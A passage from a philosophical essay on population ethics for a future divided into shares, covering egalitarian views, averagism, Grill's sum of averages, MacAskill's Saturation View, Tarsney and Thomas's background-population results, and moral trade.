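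Deontic egalitarians disagree about what counts as unjust. In another of Parfit's examples, people are about to hand out some resources equally when a gust of wind scatters the resources unevenly. If the point of equal portions was to avoid favouritism, there is no need to redistribute the resources, because the uneven result involved no favouritism. Many deontic views also apply only to people who cooperate, who are owed equal portions of what they produce together. Under these views, outsiders have no claim, however badly off they are. Because the largest inequalities are between communities, egalitarians of this kind may favour less redistribution worldwide than utilitarians do.

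Deontic egalitarians could still object to the terms of a settlement, because the parties choose them. But if A's galaxies later turned out to be richer than anyone could have known, some would see nothing to correct, because nobody chose that inequality.

### Relations, institutions and choices

Other egalitarians care mainly about how people treat one another. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argues that egalitarians should try to end oppression and create a community in which people relate as equals, rather than compensate everyone for bad luck. On this relational view, A and B can differ greatly in welfare without violating equality, as long as neither dominates the other. A relational egalitarian would worry more about a settlement in which B relied on A's fleet for protection than about one in which the two never met.

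Thomas Nagel defended equality in a similar way, as a condition of healthy, fraternal relations among the members of a society. Parfit replies that this argument shows only that equality has good effects. If two societies have no relations with each other, inequality between them does no harm of this kind.

Nagel later argued for a different limit. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), he claims that people owe each other social and economic justice only if they live under a common sovereign authority that makes laws in their name. They have humanitarian duties to everyone else, but these don't require equality. Two self-governing shares could therefore be very unequal without injustice. But the parties would probably need some way to enforce their agreement, and it isn't obvious how much power an enforcing body could have before the people under it owed each other more than strangers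 do. A court that only settled border disputes presumably wouldn't create such duties, but a common government that taxed both shares and made laws for them would.

Rawls reaches a similar conclusion in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), using two examples. In the first, two societies start out equally wealthy and large. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower, more pastoral life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. In the second, one society becomes richer than the other because it does more to curb its population growth. Rawls thinks it would be unacceptable in either case to tax the richer society to benefit the poorer one.

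Tan (2001) explains in *Critical Notice* that Rawls accepts a duty to help societies too poor to support decent institutions. This duty ends once they can support them. A principle of global equality would instead require transfers for as long as any gap remained, whatever its cause.

If A and B began with equal resources, they closely resemble Rawls's second example. As long as B could maintain decent institutions with its people at 10, Rawls would not ask A to pay for anything more.

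Cosmopolitans, who think that principles of justice apply among individuals everywhere, reject this. Rawls holds that a just society must not let people's race, gender or talents determine their prospects, because these are morally arbitrary. The political theorist Charles Beitz and others reply that a person's nationality is just as arbitrary. Tan points out that the parties to Rawls's imagined global agreement represent whole peoples, not individuals. Representing people this way makes it easy to treat a society's policy as the choice of everyone who lives with the results, but in B they did not all choose it.

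Tan also objects to treating aid as a humanitarian duty. Such a duty takes the existing division of resources for granted and concerns what people should do with what they own, whereas justice concerns who should have owned the resources in the first place. This seems especially important for distant galaxies, since nobody owns them until a settlement decides who will.

Cosmopolitans need not object to dividing the future into shares. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, in *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, agrees with Rawls that a just world order can contain non-liberal societies, and regards human rights as a main demand on how they govern themselves. A cosmopolitan could likewise let each party live by its own values while objecting to the sizes of the shares.

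These views would judge a rich share beside a poor one as follows.

| View | Is the gap acceptable? |
|---|---|
| Telic, comparing everyone | No, even if the shares never have any contact |
| Telic, comparing only groups in contact | Only if the shares are isolated from each other |
| Deontic | Yes, if nobody acted unjustly in producing or maintaining it |
| Relational | Yes, if neither share dominates the other |
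| Nagel's | Yes, if the shares have no common government |
| Rawls's | Yes, once the poor share can support decent institutions |
| Cosmopolitan | Only if it results from choices made by the people who are worse off |

Most of these egalitarians could accept one share being richer than another, at least under some conditions. The exception is those who compare everyone, because they count the gap between shares as a loss in itself. To limit their comparisons to people within the same share, they would have to object to how people deal with one another instead of to inequality itself.

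### Averages that stop at a border

Averagists have their own reason to narrow the comparison. Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would be at 50. If everyone else who ever lives averages 45, the child makes the world better. But if archaeologists find that the ancient Egyptians were so numerous and happy that this average is really 55, the child makes it worse. This is the Egyptology objection again. The philosopher Jeff McMahan raised the problem in 1981, and, as Tarsney and colleagues recount, Parfit added the Egyptian example in 1984.

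Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, tries to keep the appeal of averaging while leaving the Egyptians out. The proposal is to average the lifetime welfare of the people born in each year, and then add up these averages:

V = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ,

where aₜ is the average for people born in year t. A child born today then affects only the average for this year, and people born in other centuries have no influence on whether its life is an improvement.

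Grill assigns lives to their year of birth because other choices could make it better for people to die early. Suppose one person with lifetime welfare 10 dies in the first of two years, and two people with lifetime welfare 90 die in the second. If lives counted in the year of death, the yearly averages would be 10 and 90, which sum to 100. Now suppose one of the people at 90 dies a year sooner, with a lifetime welfare of 80. The averages become 45 and 90, and the sum rises to 135, although this person is worse off and nobody is better off.

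Even when people are grouped by year of birth, the total depends on when they are born. In one of Grill's examples, two people will have welfare 90 and one will have 10. If both people with 90 are born in the first year and the person with 10 in the second, the yearly averages add up to 100. If one of the people with 90 is born in the second year instead, they add up to 140. Grill accepts this because it seems better for every generation to include good lives than for one generation to be wretched, even if the lives are the same in both cases.

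Grill defends such averaging only for future people. If you set up a trust fund for someone who will be born in 2207, and then learn that there will be twice as many people that year as you expected, Grill thinks the benefit might well be worth half as much. But Grill finds it implausible that helping someone alive today could lose value in this way.

Grill's groups are periods of time, but one could treat shares the same way, by averaging within each share and adding the results. A would then contribute 90 and B would contribute 10, whatever the other contained, so each owner could plan alone. Problems arise when people move between shares. The next table shows the effect of moving a person at 50 from a small, happy share to a much less happy one.

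| | First share | Second share | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 90, 90, 50 | 10, 10 | 86.7 |
| After the move | 90, 90 | 10, 10, 50 | 113.3 |
| After the move, with everyone 9 units worse off | 81, 81 | 1, 1, 41 | 95.3 |

The move raises both averages because the person's welfare is below the first share's average and above the second's. No one's welfare has changed, but the sum of the averages is much higher. It is still higher than before even if all five people lose 9 units of welfare.

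Tarsney and colleagues make this objection to Grill's own view, using a delayed birth instead of a migrant. Two people with welfare 21 and 31 are born in the first period, and one with welfare 11 is born in the second. The averages are 26 and 11, for a sum of 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and all three people are one unit worse off, the averages become 30 and 15, and the sum rises to 45. Statisticians call the effect the Okie paradox, after a joke by the comedian Will Rogers that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

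If exactly the same people exist in two outcomes, and every one of them is worse off in the second, then surely the second is not better. Adding up averages can violate this principle, and this is a decisive problem. Total and average utilitarianism both respect the principle, but Tarsney and colleagues argue that any view in between is open to the objection, as long as people can belong to different groups in different outcomes. When the groups are shares, Grill cannot be defended by claiming that a person born at another time would be a different person, because people remain the same when they cross a border.

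Someone who adds up the averages of shares would also have an incentive to draw more borders. A's billion people at 90 contribute 90 as a single share. If A's owners split it into ten shares of 100 million people, those shares would contribute 900, though nobody's life had changed. Similarly, 91 shares with an average of 1 would count as better than one share at 90, even if each of the 91 held only one person.

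A defender could say that a share is a real community with interests of its own. Tarsney and colleagues deny that the people born in a certain period form a group of this kind, but they allow that organised groups such as clubs and corporations might. A self-governing share is more like a club than a birth cohort. Even so, it would be strange to promote the interests of shares in a way that made everyone living in them worse off.

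Tarsney and colleagues consider the idea that two lives should affect each other's value only if the people stand in some morally significant relation, such as trading or belonging to the same political community. They observe that such relations don't divide people into separate groups. If A trades with B, and B trades with C, A may still have nothing to do with C. A relational egalitarian can deal with this by counting the gaps between A and B and between B and C, and ignoring the one between A and C. An averagist can't do the same, because an average requires a definite list of people. If A and B belong on the same list, and so do B and C, then A and C must be on it too.

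Grouping people by when they are born would be no easier in a future spread across galaxies. According to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant births came first. Anyone who used Grill's view to compare distant shares would therefore have to say either that the value of the future depends on how fast the observer is moving or that one observer's measurements are morally privileged. Tarsney and colleagues find neither option appealing.

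An averagist could avoid adding up averages by caring only about the average in their own share. But this would give them a reason to get rid of anyone below it. When the person at 50 leaves the first share, its average rises from 76.7 to 90, and it would rise just as much if leaving made that person's life terrible.

### Counting only what one can affect

Someone might ignore other shares for the more practical reason that they can't affect them. Tarsney and Thomas discuss such a proposal, which Nick Bostrom named a causal domain restriction. When deciding what to do, we apply our axiology only to the people in our causal future, meaning those our actions could still affect. This excludes the Egyptians and any aliens too far away for us to influence.

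This would do little to simplify the negotiations. When the parties divide the future, they can still influence what happens in every share, so everyone who will live in A or B counts. People in distant shares stop counting only later, as the expansion of the universe carries their galaxies out of reach.

The restriction could then make A's owners change their minds for no good reason. In the earlier example, an averagist who takes B into account should prefer 3 billion people at 50 in A to 1 billion at 90. Once B is out of reach, the same averagist should prefer the 1 billion at 90. The founders of A would therefore want to prevent their successors from changing the plan, even though the successors would hold the same theory and might have the same information.

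Tarsney and Thomas's example of the two planners shows how wasteful such conflicts can be. The planners end up with an average of 3.5. If they had created the person at 0 and then the three people at 5, the average would have been 3.75 by the earlier planner's reckoning and 5 by the later one's. The argument comes essentially from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who published it in 1989.

A binding contract could solve this problem. If the later planner promised in advance to create the three people at 5, the earlier one could safely create the person at 0. But the contract would have to be very secure, because the later planner would afterwards think it better to create one person at 6. Tarsney and Thomas note that a single person whose aims shift over time might avoid the problem by resolving to stick to a plan. The successive owners of a share would need to stick to one across generations.

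Tarsney and Thomas also have a more basic objection. It is easy to understand wanting to make the world better, but much harder to see why we should make the world as a whole worse just because doing so raises the average in the part we can affect. The restriction also might not exclude enough. For example, wild animals that live over the next century are in our causal future and so would still count, even though most of our choices will have little effect on how many of them live at each welfare level.

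### Comparing only similar lives

One could instead let lives affect each other's value only when they are alike, regardless of where people live. The Saturation View, which MacAskill developed with Tarsney and published as a draft in April 2026, works this way. It holds that variety has value in its own right. It starts by comparing two worlds. In one, a vast number of people live excellent and extraordinarily varied lives. In the other, the same number of people all live exact copies of the single best of those lives. The second world has more total welfare, a higher average and less inequality, but MacAskill thinks the first is better.

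The Forethought draft describes a landscape of possible kinds of life or experience, in which similar kinds are close together. MacAskill compares each good life to a light switched on at its own point in the landscape. The life adds light there in proportion to its welfare, and smaller amounts at nearby points. The more light a point already has, the less any further light adds to its brightness, which can never exceed a certain limit. The value of a world is the total brightness from good lives across the landscape, minus a corresponding total for bad lives.

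All the points that a population lights up make up its footprint. If the footprints of two populations P and Q don't overlap at all, then

V(P and Q together) = V(P) + V(Q).

If two shares' footprints don't overlap, only one of the two populations contributes at any given point in the landscape, so neither reduces what the other adds. MacAskill thinks the landscape might contain trillions of trillions of different forms of life, which would leave plenty of room for such shares. Their owners could plan as independently as totalists, however unequal the shares were.

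Even similar lives hardly affect each other while there are few of them. On one function that Forethought's draft suggests, brightness is still proportional to welfare to within about one part in 10,000 when brightness is halfway to its limit. MacAskill therefore thinks that totalism gives nearly the right answers in normal situations. But a divided future might not be normal, since each party could fill whole galaxies with lives of one kind.

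Suppose each of two shares could produce 1,000 billion units of welfare from lives of kind K, or 800 billion from lives of a completely different kind, L. In the simplified version used earlier, each kind is worth 100T/(100 + T), where T is its total welfare in billions. One share of K is worth 90.9. If both shares produce K, they are worth only 95.2 together, so the second adds 4.3. If one produces K and the other produces L, they are worth 179.8 together, although total welfare is lower.

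If both owners accept the Saturation View, they should easily agree to make their shares different. But the people who live in the shares might each want the best life for themselves, and K is better for them. In his responses to readers of the Forethought draft, MacAskill suggests that variety could therefore be a moral public good. Everyone might prefer a future in which different groups live very differently, but none of them would bring it about by choosing only for themselves.

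A neighbour who doesn't care about variety might be able to provide it with little loss to their own goals. Suppose a totalist plans to produce 1,000 billion units of welfare from lives of kind K. Producing ten very different kinds of life instead might reduce the total by 1%. On the simplified formula, this would raise the value of the totalist's share from 90.9 to 497. The owner of another share who accepted the Saturation View could compensate the totalist many times over and still gain. An averagist who wanted the totalist to create far fewer people would have to offer much more compensation.

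Some critics don't accept that variety has any value in itself. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from the uniform world to the varied one makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. In the responses to the Forethought draft, MacAskill answers that the value lies in the pattern as a whole, and that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must also sometimes accept a loss that benefits nobody. He adds that most of us would prefer a long life of different wonderful experiences to one that repeats the best moment forever, even if we never got bored.

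*The Reified Referent*, a reply to MacAskill, argues that a pattern that perhaps nobody experiences can't matter morally, and that MacAskill's view in effect invents a being to enjoy it. This objection seems particularly strong for a divided future. A person can remember and appreciate the variety in their own life, but the inhabitants of two separate galaxies may know nothing of the variety between them. MacAskill's comparison with a single life requires us to think of everyone as part of one collective person, which many people will reject.

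It is also hard to say which lives are similar. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* points out that MacAskill adjusts the landscape to fit the moral judgements he and his collaborators already hold, rather than basing it on independent facts. This is a common way to build a moral theory, and he is open about it, but it could cause trouble between parties who have to apply the theory. If two shares both contained happy musicians, their owners might disagree about whether the second share was a duplicate or a valuable addition, and have no neutral way to settle the matter.

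The view can also direct help away from the people who need it most. If the units of value are whole lives, it can favour giving a small benefit to a well-off person with an unusual life over giving a larger benefit to a worse-off person whose life resembles many others. The people in A could therefore have a weaker claim to help just because B was full of people like them. Partly for this reason, the Forethought draft leans towards counting individual experiences instead of whole lives.

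MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against the view concerns suffering. If suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, then adding more does hardly any harm once enough of a similar kind exists. Suppose B already contains 10,000 billion units of one kind of suffering. On the simplified formula, if A's owners create 20 billion people who suffer in the same way at −50, the value of the future falls by only 0.09. If they also create a billion people at 0.1 whose lives are of some new kind, it rises by 0.10. Together, the two changes count as a slight improvement, even though the 20 billion people suffer just as much as they would if B were empty.

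In reply, the Forethought draft argues that any view that limits how bad the world can be will have similar results when people are uncertain. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or already full of suffering, and you don't know which. You could do nothing, or you could take an option that creates one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. On such a view, the second option has the higher expected value if the full universe is already close enough to the worst possible.

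One could avoid this by letting the badness of suffering add up without limit while the value of happiness still approaches a limit. A's owners would then count new suffering in full, whatever B contained. But they could also be willing to give up almost everything good in their own share to make vast suffering in another share slightly less likely.

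## Very large populations that no one can reach

An averagist's plan for share A depends on share B because B's people make up a large part of the population. If far more people live in places that neither party can reach, changes in B hardly affect the average, and the averagist can almost ignore B when planning A. Tarsney and Thomas prove that something similar happens on many non-additive views. If the background population (the lives that exist at the same welfare levels whichever option one chooses) is large enough, these views rank options almost exactly as some additive or at least separable view would. Tarsney and Thomas credit Carl Shulman with sketching the argument, without the formal results, in a 2014 blog post.

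### From an average to a critical level

Let Z be a background population with average welfare c, and let X be the people whom a party could add to it. Let |X| be the number of people in X, and let S(X) be the sum of (w − c) over them, where w is each person's welfare. A critical-level utilitarian with critical level c would assign X the value S(X).

The total welfare of Z is c × |Z|, and the total welfare of X is c × |X| + S(X). Adding these and dividing by the number of people gives

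average of X + Z = c + S(X) ÷ (|X| + |Z|).

Adding X therefore changes the average by S(X) ÷ (|X| + |Z|), while adding Y instead would change it by S(Y) ÷ (|Y| + |Z|). When X and Y differ in size, so do the denominators, and an averagist may prefer Y even though S(X) is greater. But as Z grows, |X| and |Y| become negligible beside |Z|, and the ratio of the denominators approaches 1. The averagist then prefers whichever option has the greater S.

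Tarsney and Thomas also calculate how large the background must be. If S(X) is greater than S(Y), the averagist prefers X once

|Z| > (|X| × S(Y) − |Y| × S(X)) ÷ (S(X) − S(Y)).

In the earlier example, A's resources could support either 3 billion people at 50 or 1 billion at 90. If the background average is 10, S is 120 billion for the larger population and 80 billion for the smaller, and the averagist prefers the larger once the background exceeds 3 billion people. B's 99 billion are more than enough. The closer the two values of S are, the larger the background must be. If the larger plan supported only 2 billion people at 50.1, S would be 80.2 billion against 80 billion, and the averagist would join the critical-level utilitarian in preferring the larger plan only if the background exceeded 399 billion people.

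The two views also come to agree on how much better one option is than another. If c is 10, a critical-level utilitarian thinks that adding a billion people at 90 is worth twice as much as adding a billion at 50, and the averagist's ratio also approaches two. This matters for a settlement because parties who trade or gamble need to know how much each option is worth to them, not only which is best.

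Variable value views approach the same critical-level view, because they resemble averagism once the population is large. There is no general formula for how large it must be. Tarsney and Thomas point out that these views can stay close to totalism up to any population size, depending on when the function g flattens out. With g(n) = n ÷ (n + 10), as before, a new life must be above 9.1 to add value when 99 billion people already exist at 10, and above 9.99 when 9,900 billion do.

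### Egalitarians and rank discounters

Egalitarians who subtract a penalty for inequality come to resemble prioritarians. On the totalist version with the mean absolute difference, a new person at welfare w adds approximately

f(w) = w − 2α × (average gap between w and the welfare levels in Z) + α × MD(Z).

This function depends on the background, but no longer on anyone else the parties might create. A unit of welfare has a weight of 1 + 2α if the recipient is worse off than everyone in the background, and 1 − 2α if better off than everyone in it. With α at 0.4, these weights are 1.8 and 0.2.

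Suppose nearly everyone in the background lives close to zero. A's people at 90 and B's people at 10 are then all better off than the background, so a unit counts for 0.2 in either share. Without the background, this egalitarian supported transfers from A to B as long as B's people gained at least 21% of what A's people lost. With the background, B's people would have to gain at least as much as A's people lost, as a totalist would require. The gap between A and B is as wide as before, but it barely affects the average gap in a population made up almost entirely of other people.

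A different measure of inequality can preserve more of the egalitarian's concern. One version values a population at the welfare level that would be just as good if everyone had it. If e is that level for the background population, each new person at welfare w adds g(w) − g(e), so e is the critical level, and g still gives priority to the worse off. If half the background is at 70 and half at 200, as in the earlier example, a new life must be above 93 to count as an improvement, whereas an averagist would require 135.

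Geometric rank discounting gives a more extreme result. Each background person who ranks between two possible recipients multiplies the better-off recipient's weight by β. With β at 0.9, a unit for the worse-off recipient counts about 216 times as much as a unit for the better-off one if 50 people rank between them, and about 42,000 times as much if 100 do. The ratio rises without limit as the background grows. If the background includes people above, below and between all the welfare levels at stake, the view approaches critical-level leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst off. The critical level is the highest welfare level in the background, so every new life below that level counts as a loss, which helps explain the Snobbish Conclusion.

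If the weights instead level off above zero, the view approaches totalism, at least among options in which nobody is worse off than the worst-off people in the background. Every new person then gets nearly the same weight, because so many people already rank below them.

### How many lives are out of reach

These theorems matter in practice only if the background is large. Tarsney and Thomas begin with animals that lived on Earth before us. They cautiously assume that at least 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. This gives at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals. The same method gives at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the last 500 million years. Only about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived.

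One might object that a mouse should count for less than a person in an average. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of one fiftieth, which would still leave a background of about 10¹⁶. Weighting mammals by lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex would leave about 10¹³, a thousand times the number of humans alive today.

Tarsney and Thomas illustrate the effect of such numbers with a choice about human survival. Suppose 10 billion people are alive now at an average welfare of 1, and 10¹⁷ people will live later at an average of 2 unless a catastrophe occurs. The chance of catastrophe is one half, and the background average is zero. The table, based on their results, shows how much average welfare the present generation should sacrifice to reduce that chance by one in a billion.

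| View | Size of background | Worthwhile sacrifice per person |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | None | 0.000000002 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 0.000004 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 0.02 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, level 0 | Any | 0.02 |

A background population of 10¹³ makes the averagist's sacrifice 2,000 times larger, but it is still tiny by critical-level standards, and doubling the future population would barely change it. Averagism and the critical-level view agree only when the background population is much larger than both the present and future populations.

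If 10 billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, there would be 10¹⁷ future people. Parties who divide up galaxies could create far more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that a civilisation spread across space could support 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each, perhaps as digital minds. There would then be 2 × 10³¹ future lives for every past vertebrate in Tarsney and Thomas's estimate. Past animals would not noticeably affect the average, and A would depend on B as much as before.

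Only civilisations that we can never reach could provide a large enough background. We could in principle reach about 20 billion of the roughly 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe. Cosmologists infer from the lack of measurable curvature in space that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times larger than the observable part, and so at least 154 times larger than the part we can reach. If populous civilisations are equally common everywhere, more than 99% of their inhabitants are beyond our influence.

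Even a population of the minimum size would greatly weaken A's dependence on B. Suppose A and B together fill the reachable universe with their 100 billion people, and 15,300 billion others live elsewhere at an average of 10. To raise the overall average, new lives in A would have to be above 10 if B's people were at 10, and above only about 10.5 if B's people were at 90. But nobody knows whether such civilisations exist, and Tarsney and Thomas call the idea entirely speculative. If we are alone, nothing weakens A's dependence on B.

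### What the parties would still want from each other

If the background is large enough, the value an averagist places on share A no longer depends on what B contains, though they still care what happens in B. They now want every share to contain lives above c and no lives below it. Share A, with its billion people at 90, is worth 90 billion to them if c is zero and 30 billion if c is 60. The next table gives the value of B itself, in billions of units.

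| What share B contains | Value if c is 0 | Value if c is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 99 billion people at 70 | 6,930 | 990 |
| 99 billion people at 10 | 990 | −4,950 |
| 1 billion people at −50 | −50 | −110 |

The average is probably near zero if the background consists mostly of small animals, since most of them die very young. An averagist would then agree with a totalist about almost everything. They would be glad to see B full of mildly happy people, would want to populate as many galaxies as they could, and would lose almost nothing if a totalist took over A. Tarsney and Thomas think the average might be slightly negative because of the suffering in nature. The averagist would then differ from the totalist in an unattractive way, since with c at −1, for example, they would count adding a life at −0.5 as a gain.

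If the background consists mostly of thriving alien societies, c could be high. With c at 60, each of B's 99 billion mildly happy lives counts as a loss of 50 units. The averagist would give up A and 164 more shares like it to prevent those lives, and would prefer a billion miserable people in B to the 99 billion mildly happy ones. Average utilitarianism can't avoid such results, because c can take any value. For almost any two welfare levels, there is some background against which adding people at the lower level is better than adding people at the higher one.

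Advanced aliens could also live very badly, or anywhere in between. Two averagists who agree about everything in A and B could therefore make opposite demands of B's owners because they disagree about life in galaxies they will never see. Such a disagreement would not change what totalists demand, since their critical level is zero whatever aliens are like.

People in a neighbouring share can also be part of the background. Tarsney and Thomas define the background as the number of lives sure to exist at each welfare level whichever option one chooses, even if the choice affects who those people are. If a binding settlement commits B's owners to 99 billion people at 10, A's owners can count them as background when choosing their own plan, and use a critical level of about 10. In a future divided into a hundred equally populous shares, every party would have 99 times as many people outside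 its share as inside it. Each averagist could then work out a critical level from the contract and plan alone.

This solution would require the contract to specify how many people will live in each share and how well, which is far more intrusive than an agreement about borders. It also would not help the parties reach a settlement, because until they sign, each can still change its plans in response to the others'.

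### Not knowing how many people there are

An averagist who is almost sure that a vast background exists should not necessarily act as though it does. Suppose they think there is a 99% chance that 15,300 billion people live out of reach, and a 1% chance that the 100 billion people in A and B are the only ones. A given increase in the welfare of people in A and B would raise the overall average 154 times as much if they were alone. If the averagist maximises the expected average, the 1% possibility therefore has a weight of 0.01 × 154, or 1.54, and the other has a weight of 0.99, so the unlikely possibility has about 61% of the total. If the unreachable population were a million times the size of A and B's, the unlikely possibility would have 99.99%.

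The averagist should then plan A almost entirely for the case in which nobody else exists, and in that case A depends fully on B. The convergence results extend to gambles only when a large enough background population is certain to exist. No one can be certain of this, and that uncertainty could restore most of the dependence that a large universe seemed to remove.

Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, applies this reasoning to the extreme case of solipsism, the hypothesis that only you exist. Tarsney imagines an averagist, Ava, who gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion and otherwise believes that the world contains 10¹⁸ individuals. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units each to a thousand others.

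If the others are real, helping them raises the average by 10⁶ ÷ 10¹⁸, or 10⁻¹². If Ava is alone, taking the unit raises the average by a full unit, or 10⁻⁹ after multiplying by the probability that she is alone. Taking the unit therefore has a thousand times the expected value of helping, although Ava is almost certain that helping would do a million times more good. Her own welfare gets a billion times as much weight as anyone else's.

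Tarsney has a reasonable case for giving solipsism a probability as high as one in a billion. He thinks we know so little about metaphysics that we should allow at least a 10% chance that our ordinary picture of the world is deeply wrong. He gives at least a tenth of that 10% to alternatives philosophers have already described, and solipsism is not millions of times less plausible than the others. In Ava's case, any probability above about one in a trillion is enough.

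Related views have the same problem to different degrees. On one variable value view that Tarsney considers, with a population of 10²², an agent's own welfare gets at least 10,000 times as much weight as anyone else's. The problem is much worse under rank discounting. Even with β at 0.99999, a unit of welfare for someone who ranks above a billion others counts for about 1/10⁴³⁴³ as much as a unit for the only person in the world.

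Ignoring very small probabilities would not help an averagist who is choosing between more probable hypotheses. In Tarsney's example, an averagist thinks there is a 1% chance of 10²⁰ lives in all and a 99% chance of 10⁵⁰. They should still give the smaller population 10²⁸ times as much weight in their decisions, and few people would recommend ignoring a 1% chance.

Another proposal is to divide the expected total welfare by the expected number of people. Large populations then dominate the calculation, so the averagist can plan for the background that probably exists. But this rule can favour an option that is worse however things turn out. In Tarsney's example, a coin toss determines what each of two options produces:

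| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 |
| Second | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 |

The second option has the higher average whether the coin lands heads or tails. Yet the rule gives the first option a value of 19 (190 ÷ 10) and the second a value of only 12 (120 ÷ 10).

*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a post on an online forum, suggests changing the probabilities instead. It relies on the self-indication assumption, which is the assumption that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all possible people. Your existence is then evidence for a large population, because more possible people live in large worlds. If one world has 154 times as many people as another, its probability relative to the smaller world rises by a factor of 154, which exactly cancels the smaller world's advantage. The averagist with the 99% and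 1% probabilities would again give the large background 99% of the weight.

The assumption also has an extreme consequence, as readers of the post observed. If one starts out thinking there is any chance that infinitely many people exist, it seems to require becoming certain that they do. The readers also noted that the problem comes back if one is even slightly unsure of the assumption. An averagist who adopts it to avoid egoism therefore has to say what the average of an infinite population is.

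### An average over infinitely many people

Pivato (2023), in *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, notes that widely accepted cosmological theories make it probable that the universe is infinite, and that its population is then probably infinite too. The convergence results may not hold in that case, even though any finite share would be a negligible part of the whole, because the critical level is the background average and an infinite population may not have a definite average.

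Suppose infinitely many people live at 90 and infinitely many at 10. If we count one person from each group in turn, the average approaches 50. If we count 99 people at 10 for every person at 90, it approaches 10.8. Both methods eventually count everyone, so the number of people at each level does not determine the average.

Pivato proposes using people's positions in space and time to settle the matter, by means of the Cesàro average. This is the value that the average of the first n welfare levels in an endless sequence approaches as n grows. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) shows that when this average exists, it is also the limit of discounted utilitarian values as the discounting becomes negligible. But it doesn't always exist. If one person has welfare 90, the next two have 10, the next four have 90, and so on in groups that double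 in size, the running average swings between about 37 and 63 forever.

When people are spread through space as well as time, the average also shouldn't depend on who measures it. *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* therefore requires the average to be the same for observers at any position and velocity. This avoids the problem that relativity creates for averaging over people born in the same year.

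A more serious difficulty for a settlement is that no finite group of people can change an average of this kind over an infinite population. A and B could contain any finite number of people, in bliss or in torment, and the average would stay the same. Someone who cared only about that average would have no reason to request or oppose anything in a negotiation.

Tarsney and Thomas suggest a way round this. As a finite background population grows, averagism approaches a critical-level view. If two infinite populations differ only in a finite part, an averagist could use that view to compare just those parts. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) helps to make sense of this. It uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities, to give infinite sums more exact values. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω, 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω, and raising one term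 by 7 raises a sum by exactly 7.

If the background contains ω people with an average of c, adding X changes the average by S(X) ÷ (ω + |X|). This change is infinitely small but not zero, so an averagist can still tell gains from losses. However, Ord's sums take their terms in a particular order. Generations on one planet have a natural order, but galaxies in an infinite universe have no obvious first member. With infinitely many people at 90 and infinitely many at 10, c could be 50 or 10.8 depending on the order in which one counts them. Two averagists who knew every fact about the universe could therefore disagree about whether a neighbour who created people at 30 made things better or worse.

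## Whether a division into shares can last

A division into shares could be unstable in three ways. All the parties might agree to replace it because another arrangement is better by each party's standards. A group of parties might do better by leaving and making its own arrangements. One party might gain by breaking the terms while the others kept them. Each is more likely when parties care what other shares contain, but the remedies differ. Better bargaining can replace an arrangement that nobody wants, but a party tempted to cheat needs a reason to keep the terms.

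### Bargains that every party prefers

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In one example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul cares most about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed their mind about what matters. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that at least one party prefers and no party would rather avoid.

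The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can often deal with harmful side effects by bargaining. If a factory has the right to pollute and its smoke dirties a laundry's washing, the laundry can pay the factory to install a filter. If the laundry instead has a right to clean air, the factory can pay for permission to pollute. As long as the rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the two should reach an arrangement where neither can do better without making the other worse off. To an averagist in charge of share A, the 99 billion people at welfare 10 in share B are like the smoke, because they lower the average. If the settlement lets B's owners create whomever they like, the averagist has to pay them to do something else.

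This could be easy if B's owners value wilderness. Suppose they plan to settle B but would be almost as happy to leave it empty. The averagist could offer them most of A as additional wilderness if they leave B empty, keeping only enough territory for a small population at 90. The overall average would rise from 10.8 to 90, and both parties would gain. The averagist can give up so much of A because, once nobody lives below 90, the number of people living at that level doesn't affect the average.

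The harder part is what Ord calls counterfactual trust. The averagist has to believe that B's owners would have settled B without the deal, and even the owners may not be sure of this. Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop, and lovers of wilderness might likewise plan a vast population they never wanted. Ord thinks this could waste much of the benefit of moral trade in some areas but is unlikely to make trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good.

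A totalist neighbour is much harder to compensate. Suppose two shares are equally large, and each can support 100 people at 10, 10 people at 90, or some mixture of the two. These figures, and those in later examples with shares of this size, are invented. The totalist prefers the 100 people, whose welfare totals 1,000, to the 10 people, whose welfare totals 900, while the averagist prefers the 10 because their average is higher. If the totalist creates fewer people at 10, the averagist can make up for the loss only by creating more of them in the other share, which brings the average back to where it was. Any shift of resources between the two uses raises either the total or the average and lowers the other, so no fixed plan for the two shares is better for both parties.

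A gamble can be better for both, as the next table shows.

| Arrangement | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Each party uses its own share | 1,900 | 17.3 |
| The totalist uses both shares | 2,000 | 10 |
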